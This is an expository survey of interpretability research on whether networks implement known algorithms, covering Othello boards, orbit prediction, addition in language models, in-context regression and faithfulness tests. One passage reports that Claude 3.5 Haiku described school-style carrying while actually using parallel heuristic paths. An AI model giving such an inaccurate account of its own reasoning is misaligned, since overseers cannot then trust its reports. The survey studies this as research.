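Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks also rely on the board when they learn something new. For each of 100 small tasks, they assigned 0 or 1 at random to each board, retrained a network on 100 examples, and examined its answers for other lists of moves. If the network organises what it knows by board, lists that reach the same board should get the same answer, and lists that reach different boards should often get different ones. They call this an inductive-bias probe because it tests how a network tends to generalise. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read the network's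 activations.

A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An identical transformer with no Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict Othello moves therefore gave no advantage on either score, and in four other designs it improved the first score but lowered the second.

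The networks seemed to group boards by their legal moves. They gave more similar answers for two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers retrained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

A network can store a board without relying on it when it learns a new task, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the probes that read Othello-GPT's board almost perfectly. The result depends on what a network learns easily as well as on what it already contains, as in the retraining test on networks that computed 2x + 2. The networks in the 2025 study also chose a legal move only about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT, and the Othello retraining test covered only the first ten moves of a game.

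The same study trained a transformer on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted their positions extremely well. Vafa and colleagues then retrained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search instead returned cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Four other samples gave four more formulas, all wrong. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself could have succeeded.

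Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the set-up was partly to blame. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 arbitrary tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it never did so accurately. Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training. A transformer given 100 past positions stored the shape of the orbit's ellipse, as in Kepler's description, while one given only the last two stored the force, as in Newton's.

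The evidence comes from linear probes, which explained about 99.8% or more of the variance in the quantities each network supposedly used, but also about 90% in those it supposedly didn't. The difference is clear, but it doesn't establish that either network calculates with the quantities it supposedly uses. If they do, the amount of history available to a network may determine which of two known methods it matches, even when the orbits are the same.

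### How much the board reveals about the steps

We learn little about how Othello-GPT computes the board from finding one inside it. A loop, a set of local rules and an approximate copy of earlier boards would all produce a board that researchers could read with a probe and change with an edit. The finding is therefore about equally likely under each method, which makes the likelihood ratio between them close to 1. The networks that Chawla and colleagues trained on two games support this, because they stored both boards in a similar way even when the games updated them by different rules.

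The board representation is much better evidence against methods that don't need a board, such as memorising openings. Editing it changes the predicted moves, which also suggests that the network works out the board and then finds the legal moves, roughly as a programmer would. A matching representation makes that division likely, but each part still has to be tested separately. The network's architecture was a better guide to how it works out the board, because the architecture rules out updating the board move by move, as a programmer would.

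## Ordinary addition in large language models

Most people learn the same algorithm for addition at school. To add 36 and 59, you write one number under the other and start on the right. Since 6 + 9 is 15, you write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, so the answer is 95. Large language models can do sums like this, although nobody designed them to. They learn by predicting text, which contains plenty of sums and explanations of carrying.

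To match the steps of the school algorithm, a model would have to store the carry and use it to work out the next digit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, presents the algorithm in a form that lets researchers test for this. In 57 + 66, the units produce a 3 and a carry, and the carry is added to the 5 and the 6 to make the tens digit 2. If a model follows these steps, copying its stored carry from this sum into a sum that doesn't need one should raise the second sum's tens digit by one.

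There are two reasons to doubt that a language model would work like this. Many models read 36 as a single token, so they don't receive its digits separately. Models also write their answers from left to right, while carries move from right to left.

### Rules that each cover part of the answer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number was one token. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers to the final position, where neurons in the middle and later layers produce the answer. This circuit alone preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of those layers were enough.

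Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raised the score of 158 a little, and no single neuron established the answer. Nikankin and colleagues called this a bag of heuristics, as other researchers had described Othello-GPT.

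An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. A match required an overlap of more than 60% between the prompts that activated a neuron and those the rule predicted would activate it. The researchers chose the types after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that their idea of a recognisable pattern influenced the choice.

The ablations are better evidence. Blanking all the neurons labeled with one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts where that rule applied, and by less on other prompts. The neurons therefore do roughly what their labels describe, and other rules partly make up for the missing one.

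These tests do not show how the rules fit together. If some neurons narrow down the size of the answer and others its last digit, the rules could combine quite systematically, much like the overlapping groups of numbers that McCracken and colleagues described in modular addition.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, a Fourier transform of the activations after the first layer showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The researchers added a wave with a period of 100 and a straight line, and described each number a by nine quantities:

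a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They called this a generalised helix because a point that moves round a circle and along a line at the same time traces a helix. They proposed that the models add by a version of the Clock, rotating each circle by an amount set by the second number.

We can work through 36 + 59 on two of the circles, with no carry between them. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. The period-100 circle would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the period-10 circle.

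Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on a different sum and patching in information about the original first number. Patching in the real activations raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. The fitted helix alone raised it by 7.21, a standard statistical summary of the same size by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09.

### Is it more than a good fit?

Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the modular-addition work inspired their proposal, so they were looking for a Clock. They also had some freedom in choosing the waves. They included the period of 100 partly because we count in tens, and the period of 2 showed up when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361.

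Enough waves can fit almost any curve, so the researchers ran controls. When they shuffled the order of the numbers and fitted the same formula, patching in the result had no useful effect. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the statistical summary on the other 20%. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the whole layer's activations for that number, so GPT-J relies on the information in the helix when it adds.

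The waves alone would have been much weaker evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports the same periodic pattern in the training text itself, in how often each number appears. It also reports that only some of the systems with these waves cleanly encode remainders. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found similar waves in all six models it examined. Finding them in another language model should no longer surprise us, and wouldn't show how that model adds.

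The evidence for the Clock itself is also weak. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads move the helices for a and b to the final position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. They regard the answer's helix as compelling evidence for the Clock, but a model that stores numbers as helices would probably store the answer as one regardless of how it computed it. A memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5 could also produce that helix.

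They suspected that the neurons multiply sines and cosines but, like Nanda and colleagues, they couldn't isolate this step. In Llama3.1-8B, the answer's helix had a weaker effect, which they took as a sign that the model may use other methods.

GPT-J's mistakes are more informative about carrying. It got 19.5% of the sums wrong. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Forgetting to carry would make answers that are 10 too low especially common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind.

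They instead traced the errors to the final scores, which rise and fall with a period of 10. When the answer is 95, the numbers 85 and 105 also get high scores. This counts against a faulty version of the school algorithm, but it isn't specific evidence for the Clock, because any method that determines the last digit more reliably than the answer's size would make the same mistakes.

### Two paths to 95

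In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a set of 30 million features to imitate the model's neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers traced how these features influenced one another on a single prompt, then tested the result by changing features in the original model.

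"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two main paths in parallel to add 36 and 59. In one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated an entry in a memorised table, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

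The rough path can be off by as much as 4 without changing the answer. But it needs more than the tens digits, because a number in the thirties plus one in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. The rough sizes of the whole numbers provide the information that a carry would.

The memorised table is a real match with part of the school method, but the architecture makes this fairly unsurprising. Suppose a single unit adds one signal from each number and is active above some threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those pairs use the same four signals. It therefore can't be active for only the pairs that sum to 5. The model needs an intermediate step, and a table of particular combinations is an obvious candidate.

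The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active outside ordinary sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to work out the year, 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The last digit changed from 5 to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9, which is strong evidence that the model uses the table. The complete account of 36 + 59 is less certain. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they selected their examples from the successes.

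The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The arithmetic is right, but the researchers found that Claude had used the same two paths to produce its answer in that conversation. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

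If so, Claude would probably describe carrying whether or not it carried, so its description is almost no evidence that it did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models sometimes reported on themselves accurately, though not consistently. Researchers have to check a report against the model's activations before using it to support a claim about the algorithm.

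### How far the accounts conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides this research into a camp that favours algorithms as the explanation, which includes Kantamneni and Tegmark, and a camp that favours heuristics. Both camps studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they can't simply be describing different models.

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with these fits preserved about 75% of the performance. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with period 10, and is active only above a threshold, will respond to sums with certain last digits. One that takes its input from the circle with period 100 will respond to a range of sums. Looking at such neurons one at a time reveals the kinds of rule that Nikankin and colleagues catalogued.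 Claude's features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" are further examples of such rules.

Researchers still disagree about whether a single procedure, such as rotating a helix, produces all these rules. The evidence supports the more modest claim that models estimate the sum's size and last digit in parallel and then combine them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) lists a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

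Two other studies suggest that place value matters more than the clock comparison implies. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and OLMo 2 process digit positions separately, even though they read each multi-digit number as one token. This resembles the columns of the school method, but it does not show that the models carry digits between columns. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) proposes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition even for months. To find what comes six months after August, it would turn August into 8, add 6 to get 14, and only then convert 14 into February. A general model may reuse the addition it has already learned, unlike small networks trained only on modular addition, which use circles that fit the modulus.

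### Networks that learn to carry

Researchers have found that small transformers that read one digit at a time can learn to carry. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) roughly compares its two-layer models to a full adder, the electronic circuit that adds two bits and an incoming carry. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Quirke and Barez found that a one-layer model learned each digit of the answer semi-independently. The model reached 99% accuracy but failed when a carry had to pass through several columns, giving 901 instead of 1001 for 555 + 446.

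Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 mostly larger models to add, subtract or do both. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. The researchers derived an algorithm from the trained models. It puts each column into one of three classes:

- If the digits add up to 10 or more, the column produces a carry (1).
- If they add up to 8 or less, it doesn't (0).
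- If they add up to 9, it depends on the column to the right (U).

The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to resolve the uncertain columns before it writes the first digit. For 555 + 448, the classes from left to right are U, U and 1. The carry from the last column passes through both uncertain columns, so the answer, 1003, starts with 1.

The algorithm that Quirke and colleagues call novel uses the same three classes that computer engineers have long used in carry-lookahead adders, circuits that work out carries without waiting for each column in turn. The networks therefore seem to match a known algorithm, though not the one taught in schools.

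An automatic search found the components the algorithm requires in all 27 accurate models that could add. Because the search was designed around the algorithm, other tests are stronger evidence. In one five-digit model, keeping 48 of 152 components and replacing the rest with averages preserved 94% of its accuracy, while keeping a random set of the same size preserved none. A harsher replacement method lowered the 94% to 62%. In four models studied more closely, swapping just the carry that decided a digit changed only that digit.

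The researchers adjusted 60% of these networks' training examples to include more hard cases, especially long chains of carries. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues that separators make the larger carries in multiplication learnable for small transformers. Ordinary text rarely requires a model to carry through many columns, so large language models may use rougher methods even though these networks learned to carry. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their algorithm transfers to large models.

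### A carry that varies continuously

How a model splits numbers into tokens may matter as much as its training data. Nikankin and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such a model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. Simple probes on the final layer could read the last digit of a column's sum with 98.6% accuracy and the incoming carry (0, 1 or 2) with 96.8% accuracy.

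Wen and colleagues propose that the model doesn't store the carry as a whole number. It estimates

(sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

and rounds down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The estimate for the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which gives a carry of 1. If the estimates are slightly noisy, errors should be common when the true value is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. The model's errors followed this pattern, and a curve based on the idea explained 80% of the variance in the error rate. But a model that carried exactly and looked only one or two columns ahead would make mistakes in much the same places.

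The researchers also pushed activations from the typical state for "carry 1, write 4" towards the one for "carry 2, write 5". The digit changed, and a smaller push was enough when the activations were already near the boundary. This test can't isolate the carry, because the same direction separates writing a 4 from writing a 5. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't located the circuit that does the addition.

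Their attempt to correct the model's mistakes better shows where it goes wrong. The model itself was right 86.3% of the time. Recalculating each digit from the probes' column sum and the true carry gave 96.0% accuracy, while using the true column sum and the probes' carry gave 90.5%. Qwen3-4B therefore seems to handle column sums better than carries. If its carry really is a continuous estimate, it reflects the rough size of everything to the right. The model would then combine an exact last digit with an approximate size in every column, much as Claude does for the whole sum.

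## Linear regression in context: is it gradient descent?

Function-vector heads seem to carry a summary of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. Such a summary could be enough if the model already knows the task from training, but not if it has to work out a new formula. To study the second case, researchers train transformers on prompts that each use a new formula.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes the usual set-up. For each prompt, the researchers choose 20 random numbers, the coefficients w, and keep them hidden from the transformer. Each example pairs an input x, also 20 random numbers, with an output y = w·x, which is found by multiplying each number in x by the matching coefficient and adding up the results. After seeing some examples, the transformer has to predict the output for a new input. Its weights stay fixed, and it can't have stored the coefficients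 there because every prompt has new ones.

In late 2022, two teams proposed that transformers solve in-context linear regression by running a known learning algorithm internally. Gradient descent was the candidate that attracted the most attention. If transformers do run gradient descent internally, a trained network can contain a small version of the process that trained it.

### Three ways to find the coefficients

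Least squares chooses the coefficients that give the smallest total squared error. Let X be the table of inputs, with one example per row, let y be the list of outputs, and let S = XᵀX. If S has an inverse, the solution is

w = S⁻¹Xᵀy

Gradient descent avoids inverting S. It starts from a guess and takes repeated steps. With N examples and a step size η, each step is

new w = w − (η/N) × Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

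Suppose there are two coefficients and two examples. The input (1, 0) has the output 3, and the input (0, 2) has the output 4. The right coefficients are (3, 2). If the coefficients start at (0, 0), the errors are −3 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input gives (−3, 0) and (0, −8), which average to (−1.5, −4). If η is 0.5, the new coefficients are (0.75, 2).

The second coefficient is now right, but each step removes only a quarter of the remaining error in the first. A larger η would speed up the first coefficient but make the second overshoot. Data that vary much more in some directions than in others are called ill-conditioned, and gradient descent can be very slow on them.

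Newton-type methods, also called second-order methods, correct for these differences. Iterative Newton improves an estimate M of the inverse of S:

new M = 2M − MSM

If S is the number 4, its inverse is 0.25. Starting from 0.1, the estimates are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. Each iteration squares the relative error, which falls from 60% to 36%, 13%, 1.7% and 0.03%. Gradient descent with a fixed step size only multiplies the error by the same factor each time.

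### What hand-set weights can do

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one attention layer can carry out one gradient step. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into positive shares adding up to 1. If gradient descent starts from zero, its prediction for a new input x after one step is

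(η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

This is a natural calculation for linear attention. The layer compares the new input with each earlier input, multiplies each result by the matching output, and adds up the products, without having to compute the coefficients explicitly. In the example above, the prediction for the input (1, 1) is 0.25 × (3 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2.75, the same as the coefficients (0.75, 2) give.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, built a more complicated version for ordinary transformers. It needs several layers to take one gradient step on one example. They also proved that a transformer can use one example to update the solution to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

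Other researchers have since proved similar results for rival methods. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that two layers of linear attention can perform one step of Newton's method for inverting a matrix. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes how to approximate the exact formula, using layer normalization (a standard rescaling step in transformers) to do the division. Since transformers can implement all these methods, the proofs give no reason to prefer any of them as an account of what training produces.

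### One trained layer

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained single layers of linear attention from random weights, using prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each. The trained layers made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also matched the hand-set ones, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. On inputs larger than any in training, the trained layers and gradient descent got worse in the same way.

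This is the strongest kind of evidence for a match, because it covers the weights themselves. The match is also unsurprising. A layer of linear attention can do little except add up products like those in the formula, and later work proved that such a layer reaches its lowest possible training loss when it implements a gradient step.

The format also made the layer's task easier by putting each input and its output in the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network performed like only one gradient step. Its first layer seemed to copy neighbouring tokens together, much like the previous-token heads that induction heads rely on. This worked only when the first layer had a softmax.

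### Deeper networks and their answers

Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on prompts with eight coefficients. Networks with eight or more layers gave nearly the same predictions as least squares. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, a large network's predictions were closest to ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

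These results show what the large networks compute but not how they compute it. With enough noiseless examples, only one answer is right, and every method that works will find it. With noise, statistical theory still determines the best prediction, so a network trained to minimize its errors should approach that prediction whatever steps it uses.

Akyürek and colleagues looked for the steps by training probes on a large network that solved problems with four coefficients. The probes could recover Xᵀy from around the seventh layer and the least-squares coefficients from around the twelfth. They did much worse on a network trained with the same coefficients in every prompt, which could solve the problems without learning from the examples. So the large network probably computes something like these quantities. But gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use Xᵀy, and the coefficients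 are the solution itself, so finding both doesn't show which method the network uses.

### Progress from layer to layer

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared how quickly a transformer, Newton's method and gradient descent approach the answer. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer like GPT-2 on regression prompts with 20 coefficients, then fitted a separate output step to each layer to get its prediction. For each layer, they found how many Newton iterations and how many gradient steps gave errors most similar to that layer's.

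Each layer from the third to the ninth made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to make the same progress, and some single layers matched hundreds of its steps. On ill-conditioned data, the network performed like 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to perform similarly.

The two methods can resemble the same network because they can produce the same sequence of predictions at different speeds. If Newton's method starts with M equal to η times the identity matrix, and each gradient step uses the sum over examples instead of the average, then

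k Newton iterations = 2ᵏ gradient steps

Four iterations give exactly the same coefficients as 16 steps, and ten give the same as 1,024. Fu and colleagues used a slightly different starting point, but their version speeds up in the same way. A researcher who looked only at one layer's prediction and was free to choose the number of steps could find a good match with either method.

The network's speed rules out plain gradient descent at one step per layer. But BFGS, another second-order method, fitted the network much as Newton's method did, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. That construction completes one iteration per layer, while the trained network seemed to complete three, so training must have produced something else.

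### One update with two names

Von Oswald and colleagues had already found that deeper linear transformers beat plain gradient descent. A variant they called GD++ fitted much better. As well as taking gradient steps, it changes the inputs in each layer:

new x = x − γSx

This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. In our example, S has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, so with γ = 0.1 the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2) become (0.9, 0) and (0, 1.2). They are now closer in length, so a single step size suits both directions better. Matching a five-layer network required tuning η and γ separately for each layer. Averaging the trained and hand-set weights also increased the loss, which it had not done for one layer, so the evidence was weaker.

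Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) filled much of this gap in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* by reading the update from the weights. They trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, which includes linear regression as a special case. One attention head per layer was enough, and the important products of weight matrices were nearly diagonal, with only three different numbers in each layer. A rule based on these numbers reproduced the activations in every layer, with an average squared difference below 0.0006 across ten seeds.

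For a single missing output, the rule is GD++. Lutz and colleagues prefer to call it EAGLE. They argue that it is closer to Newton's method because it works mainly by repeatedly evening out the data. They also point out that the network was not explicitly trained to look for coefficients, and they prove that the rule converges at a second-order rate. Defenders of the gradient-descent account can accept this. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), which von Oswald co-wrote, describes each layer as running a complex variant of gradient descent, and Fu and colleagues cite it as showing that such a variant can imitate Newton's method.

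For linear transformers, the two sides mostly agree on the steps the models carry out but disagree on what to call them. The deeper networks don't match ordinary gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues arrived at GD++ by studying trained networks, so, like the Pizza, GD++ is not a known algorithm in the sense used here, although it is related to well-known ones. Nobody seems to have extracted an equally exact rule from a trained transformer with softmax attention and layers of neurons, like the one Fu and colleagues studied.

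### Models trained on ordinary text

All these networks were trained only on regression problems or close relatives of them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, asked whether the account also holds for LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They gave the model up to eight solved examples in the prompt, separately fine-tuned it on the same examples by gradient descent, and compared the two sets of outputs on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic.

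Prompting and fine-tuning produced clearly different outputs. Their ten most probable next tokens overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. The effect of order was further evidence of a difference. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but reordering the examples in the prompt changed LLaMA's predictions, and by more than reordering changed the results of fine-tuning methods that do depend on order.

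This is good evidence against other researchers' claim that prompting a language model is equivalent to fine-tuning it. *IA2* (2025) supports the same conclusion with newer models. Prompting Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models produced different activations from fine-tuning them on the same examples.

The results are weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' account, in which gradient descent adjusts a small temporary model held in the activations and leaves the language model's own weights unchanged. Shen and colleagues tried to test this account too, by fine-tuning only one type of weight in a single layer, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible sub-model. They also objected that the hand-set construction needs more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. This objection is weak because the same computation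 can have few zeros when written in other coordinates.

Von Oswald and colleagues had said they expected their findings to explain only part of in-context learning, though their formal hypothesis covered any transformer trained to predict the next item in a sequence. Their follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), defends the broader hypothesis. It proposes that a transformer fits a temporary linear model to the sequence so far and uses gradients to update it as new tokens arrive, and it proves that linear transformers can do this. In this form, the hypothesis could apply to language models, but the proof isn't evidence that LLaMA works this way.

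### Prompts that separate the candidates

A transformer's outputs can help show which algorithm it uses if researchers choose inputs on which the candidate algorithms give different answers. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered a few examples in a prompt to force a particular wrong answer. If two systems use the same algorithm, an attack designed for one should produce the same wrong answer in the other.

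Attacks calculated for a single step of gradient descent worked on trained one-layer linear transformers. They also disrupted transformers like GPT-2 but didn't produce the intended answers, so those networks don't carry out one gradient step. Attacks also transferred poorly between those networks and least squares, even though the two give nearly the same answers on ordinary prompts.

Attacks also transferred poorly between larger networks that differed only in their seeds, but much better between those with three or six layers. The larger networks may have learned different algorithms or, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge, the same algorithm with different settings. The researchers didn't test GD++ or a Newton method that stops early. An extreme example can make the data ill-conditioned, and a Newton method that stops early would then also differ from least squares.

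Standard transformers agree with least squares only approximately, even when the agreement looks almost perfect on a graph. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that they struggle to produce very precise answers, apparently because they can't multiply accurately enough. Two other designs, trained with a special procedure, learned gradient steps that, when repeated, could reduce the squared error to about 10⁻¹³.

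On ordinary prompts, all the successful methods give nearly the same answers, so a network's agreement with one of them is almost no evidence for that method over the others. For one linear layer, the case for gradient descent is convincing because the trained weights match weights that implement it, and the agreement continues on inputs unlike those in training. For ordinary transformers, the rate at which predictions improve from layer to layer favours a second-order method, but we can't tell which one from the outputs.

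## How often interpretability methods confirm a wrong explanation

A reported match is stronger evidence the less often the test behind it passes false explanations. Researchers can rarely measure this error rate in a language model, because nobody knows which explanations are false. They can estimate it when a network is small enough that they can list every possible explanation, when someone has built the algorithm into the network, or when the network has learned nothing.

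### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One checks that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

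Some researchers find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. To test this approach, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subset of the network's neurons and connections on its own, and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then looked for logical operations that fitted the activations of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of 536 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

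Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, usually testing it by changing stored values. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR. Both passed the test perfectly, and together they fit the network in 159 different ways.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one.

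These counts aren't error rates, and they exaggerate the number of different algorithms. A circuit with a spare neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it, and an algorithm found in two places counts twice. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so an interpretation has little to fit. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. But they still found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, so richer data don't remove the problem.

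The most important result for claims about known algorithms is that both versions of XOR passed the intervention test, so passing the test had a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two algorithms.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control what a network does, and several explanations can do that. Their example is a dispute about a form of activation patching. Critics had shown that patching can change the output as expected by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. The method's developers replied, among other things, that people could still use their explanations to predict and control the model's behaviour. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the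 same predictions.

This reply is a good one for an engineer who only wants to change a model's answers. It doesn't support the claim that a network uses one known algorithm rather than another, because that claim is about which explanation is true. Explanations that agree on every tested input can also disagree on other inputs, where at least one of them will predict incorrectly.

In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring researchers to justify leaving parts of the network out of an explanation.

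### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

A language model has too many possible circuits for anyone to list, so search programs propose candidates and researchers choose between them using a faithfulness score. To calculate it, they replace the signals from outside the circuit with signals from another prompt, with averages or with zeros, then measure how closely the output matches the full model's.

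Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. For most tasks, they counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the same answers as the full model on new prompts. They used four search programs on four language-model tasks. With signals from other prompts, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the program. With zeros, the worse circuit got the better score in 41.2% of pairs overall, compared with at most 50% for a coin toss.

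Many of these mistakes are probably small. In a related experiment, the researchers exchanged some of the components in published circuits. With signals from other prompts, choosing the worse circuit typically lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On a task with one answer per prompt, that is three answers out of 300, so some of these rankings could be due to chance. But 333 of the 2,879 mistakes lowered accuracy by at least five points, and when the researchers used zeros instead of signals from other prompts, almost two thirds of the mistakes did.

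Using several scores is only a partial safeguard. For the circuits the search programs found, three common versions of the score all rated the worse circuit higher in 8.5% of comparisons.

According to the researchers, the mistakes occur because replacing outside signals gives the circuit inputs it would never normally receive, and some circuits work better with such inputs than others. They took 100 mistakes that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original signals. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that, when restored, gave the better circuit the better score. But they allowed up to 50 attempts per case, and such a search might also reverse some correct rankings.

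A circuit that reproduces more of the full model's answers doesn't necessarily follow the right steps, so the study doesn't measure how often the score selects a wrong algorithm. It does show that the score can fail at the easier task of selecting the circuit that reproduces more answers. Even a published circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions gave the full model's answer only 34% of the time.

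### Networks with a built-in algorithm

In some benchmarks, the correct explanation is known in advance. Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into a transformer, so researchers know exactly which algorithm the transformer uses. InterpBench is a collection of small, partly synthetic models, each with a specified circuit. Geng and colleagues ran their editing experiment on ten InterpBench tasks and compared the built-in circuits with edited versions of the same size.

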